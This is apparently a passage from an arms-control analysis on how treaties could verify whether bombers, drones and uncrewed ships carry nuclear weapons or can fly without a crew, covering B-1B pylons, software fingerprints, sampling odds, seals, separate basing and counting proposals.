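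The United States is putting the B-1B's external attachment points back to use. In May 2026 Boeing announced a new pylon for hypersonic and other long-range missiles. Frank Wolfe's *Boeing, USAF Conduct Preliminary Design Review of LAM Pylon for B-1B* (2026) reports that the pylon will use six points originally meant for nuclear cruise missiles. Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (2026) says those points "have largely gone unused" since the aircraft lost its nuclear role.

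The pylon does not make the B-1B nuclear-capable, because the arming wires are still missing. But satellite images can show the pylon without revealing whether the wires are there, and Russia can no longer send inspectors to check. The Air Force may also put the wires back. In its part of the 2027 defense bill, a House subcommittee proposed that the Air Force report by December 2026 on whether it could restore the B-1B's nuclear capability.

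### Proving that an aircraft needs its crew

A treaty on uncrewed platforms might require proof that a platform cannot carry a nuclear weapon, or that it cannot operate without a crew. American and Russian inspectors had experience only in checking for nuclear capability, which depends on hardware that a person can look at and measure, such as wires, switches, joints and the length of a weapons bay.

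Whether an aircraft needs a crew is much harder to establish. A cockpit shows only that people can fly it. The US Air Force was already steering a B-47 by radio in 1952. On a modern bomber, computers move the control surfaces and radio links carry data in both directions, so a software update may be enough to turn an aircraft that needs pilots into one that doesn't, and the update need not change anything on the outside.

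Inspectors could ask to read the flight software, but its owner would almost certainly refuse. The software would show them how the aircraft navigates and responds to jamming. It could also help them find a way to take control of the aircraft, which nuclear surety is supposed to prevent.

A less intrusive check would use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters a single line. Inspectors could record the fingerprint on one visit and compare it on the next. A match would show that the software was the same on both days, but not that the original program lacked an uncrewed mode or that nobody had loaded another program between the visits. Ordinary updates would also change the fingerprint several times a year.

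A government can show that a bomber can fly without a crew by flying it once with nobody aboard, but no number of crewed flights would show that it cannot.

Treaty drafters could avoid much of this difficulty by having inspectors check only for nuclear capability. If a treaty banned nuclear wiring on every platform that might operate without a crew, inspectors would not need to examine the software of a drone with no cockpit. Optionally crewed bombers with a nuclear mission would still be a problem, and the B-21 may become such a bomber if the Air Force ever adds the uncrewed mode it originally asked for.

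### Which methods carry over

| Method | Can it show nuclear capability? | Can it show an ability to operate without a crew? |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibition | Yes, for the example on display | Only if the owner chooses to demonstrate it |
| Visible features | Yes, if they match the equipment inside | No reliable sign on an aircraft with a cockpit |
| Data exchange | Only what the owner declares | Only what the owner declares |
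| Base inspection | Yes, for the few platforms checked | Perhaps indirectly, from ground control stations |
| Radiation measurement | No, only whether a nuclear weapon is there now | No |
| Check of storage sites | No, only whether warheads are nearby | No |

Exhibitions would be the easiest to adapt to drones. Under START I, the Soviet Union had 37 Tu-95RTs, naval reconnaissance aircraft from the same family as its Tu-95 bombers. It agreed to provide photographs, exhibit one, and exhibit the other 36 if the United States asked. A government with nuclear and conventional versions of a drone could do the same. But an exhibition shows only what the owner has built into that aircraft, and New START exempted up to ten test bombers from inspection. A similar exemption for drones would let a government develop a nuclear version without inspectors seeing it.

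A visible marker such as the B-52H's box costs little, but the owner could put it on a nuclear aircraft, so inspectors have to compare the marker with the wiring from time to time. On a stealth aircraft, anything that sticks out may also show up on radar. The owner of a stealth drone would therefore prefer a marker it could remove before combat, but that is when an opponent would most want to see it.

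Data exchanges listed each bomber's serial number and home base, and each government had to report changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* argues that this gave each side insight beyond what satellites could provide. Article VIII of New START, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also required a government to act if it determined that its own moves "may lead to ambiguous situations", for example by informing the other side in advance. A government sending conventional drones on armed patrols toward a border could give such notice. The rule's weakness was that each government judged for itself whether its actions were ambiguous.

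A radiation reading is out of date as soon as someone changes the payload. Neutron detectors also work best on plutonium, since highly enriched uranium emits very few neutrons. A reading could be more useful on a drone about to leave on a long patrol than on a parked bomber, because if inspectors measured the drone's payload and sealed its weapons bay just before takeoff, the result would hold until it landed. However, few governments would let foreign inspectors stand beside a combat aircraft as it left on a mission.

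#### Large fleets

The B-1B inspections covered only a small sample. Suppose the United States had secretly restored the nuclear wiring of 6 out of 60 B-1Bs. Three aircraft chosen at random from the whole fleet would have about a 28 percent chance of including at least one of these. Over five yearly visits, the chance would rise to about 80 percent, which might be enough to discourage cheating. The real odds were somewhat different because each visit covered only one of the two bases.

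Drones could be far more numerous than bombers. If a country had 1,000 drones and had secretly wired 50 for nuclear weapons, checking three would find at least one of the 50 about 14 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, inspectors would have to open nearly 60 drones on a single visit. They could also choose only from the drones the owner had declared, and a small aircraft is easier to hide than a B-1B.

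#### Vessels that stay at sea

New START allowed Russia to inspect the launch tubes of four ballistic missile submarines that the United States had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. Russia could make up to six of these inspections in total, and no more than two on any one submarine. Inspectors could examine a submarine only if it happened to be in port when they visited the base for another reason.

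An uncrewed ship that spent months at sea would be harder to find in port for an inspection, but tamper-proof seals might help. Under New START, inspectors could seal the weapons bays of American bombers in desert storage and check on later visits that the seals were intact. Inspectors could seal a missile container on an uncrewed ship in the same way. An unbroken seal on the ship's return would show that nobody had opened the container during the voyage. But the owner could replace the whole container, so each would also need a mark that nobody could copy. Firing the missiles would also break the seals, so the method is useful only before fighting starts.

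### Separate bases for nuclear and conventional bombers

Vaddi and Acton proposed rules in 2020 for the next generation of bombers, the B-21 and Russia's PAK DA. Before first deploying each aircraft, its owner would declare it nuclear or conventional. Conventional bombers would have to be kept at bases with no facilities for storing or handling nuclear weapons, and would not count toward the treaty's limits. The owner could later move an aircraft into the nuclear group, but could never move it back. Each conventional bomber would have a unique identifier, and the owner would report its trips abroad and its part in major exercises.

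This method would work equally well for drones because it depends on where an aircraft is based, not on whether it has a crew on board. Satellites could detect a drone at the wrong base or a nuclear storage site being built at a conventional one.

A government could evade the rule by leaving nuclear wiring in aircraft it had declared conventional. In a crisis, it could fly them to a nuclear base and load them with nuclear weapons there. The proposed notice of trips abroad would not cover this domestic flight. Separate basing therefore gives an opponent some warning, perhaps only a few hours, and only if it is watching at the time. A mixed base gives even less, because ground crews could load a nuclear weapon inside a hangar.

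American plans may already conflict with Vaddi and Acton's proposal, which would keep B-1Bs exempt only while they stayed at bases without nuclear weapons. If the Air Force brings nuclear weapons to Ellsworth for the first B-21s while B-1Bs remain there, those B-1Bs would lose the exemption. Vaddi and Acton also wanted to keep long-range ballistic and boost-glide missiles off converted bombers, because they feared Russia would see such missiles as a threat to its nuclear forces. Some of the hypersonic weapons planned for the new B-1B pylon could fall under that ban.

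### Counting every bomber, whatever it carries

A treaty could instead count both kinds of bomber. In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) proposed that China, Russia and the United States accept an equal limit on land-based missile launchers, submarine launchers for ballistic missiles, and bombers with a range over 2,000 kilometers. Each bomber would count as one, whether nuclear, conventional or unarmed. Converting a bomber to conventional use would no longer remove it from the total, so the B-1Bs and the disputed B-52Hs would all count. They estimated that the United States had 168 such bombers in 2021, China about 172 and Russia about 88.

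Under the proposal, inspectors would not need to trace wires or read software, and satellites could do much of the counting. The counts would reveal a build-up of large bombers of any kind, but they would not help an air-defense commander determine whether an approaching bomber was nuclear-armed.

The draft counts a bomber only if it can fly more than 2,000 kilometers with at least 5,000 kilograms of weapons. The American B61 nuclear bomb weighs less than 400 kilograms, so a drone that could carry several of them across a continent might not count. Lowering the threshold would close that gap but would also bring in many conventional drones, which governments would then have to trade against missiles and bombers. The draft also defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned" weapon-delivery vehicle without requiring it to be a missile, so the old INF dispute over armed drones could start again.

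### Checking ships and storage sites

For ships, Acton and colleagues suggest that Russia and the United States confidentially tell each other twice a year how many nuclear and conventional sea-launched cruise missiles they have deployed. A declaration of zero nuclear missiles would cover uncrewed ships too. Once the US Navy deployed its planned nuclear cruise missile, the US figure would no longer be zero, and it would not show which ships carried the missiles. Inspectors would not check the numbers, so a government could give false ones. In their 2020 paper, Vaddi and Acton called it impractical to verify limits on missiles aboard attack submarines and surface ships, which no treaty had opened to inspection.

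Acton and colleagues also propose visits to storage sites that their owners say contain no nuclear warheads. Russia and the United States would agree on two to five pairs of sites. Inspectors would arrive within 60 days and have 12 hours to search. They could open any warhead container and use radiation detectors on anything the host had covered for secrecy.

Such a visit to a drone base would detect warheads stored close to the aircraft. But with 60 days' warning, the owner could move the warheads out and bring them back after the visit, and it could veto any site. The visits would be most useful to a government that had no warheads at a base and wanted its neighbors to know. It could invite inspectors to the home base of its conventional drones before a crisis, while there was still time to arrange a visit.

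### A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed platforms

Every ballistic missile is uncrewed, so a ban would have to apply only to launch platforms and would not cover Poseidon. For an aircraft or ship that never has a crew, the ban would amount to requiring that it have no nuclear equipment, and inspectors could check a sample much as they checked the B-1B.

Intelligence agencies could also watch for the preparations that a nuclear mission normally requires, such as testing the release of a dummy bomb, training people to load the weapon and building secure storage near the drones. A government could hide some of these preparations, or skip them and accept a less reliable weapon. The most likely form of evasion is to build conventional drones with enough space and electrical power for a nuclear weapon, keep the remaining parts in a warehouse and install them in a crisis. Until the parts were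 installed, there would be no violation for inspectors to find.

The ban would be hardest to verify for a bomber with both a cockpit and a nuclear mission. Its owner would have to show that it could not fly a nuclear mission without a crew, which again raises the problem of hidden software. One possible solution is to require a crew member to arm the weapon. The bomber could have a pre-arming switch in the cockpit, like those removed from the converted B-52Hs, on a circuit not connected to any computer. Even if the aircraft could fly without a crew, it could not then arm its weapon without one.

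Inspectors could trace that circuit without reading any flight software, although they would see some of the most secret wiring on the aircraft. The owner could still fit a small motor to work the switch after the inspectors left, but that would weaken one of its own safeguards against unauthorized use.
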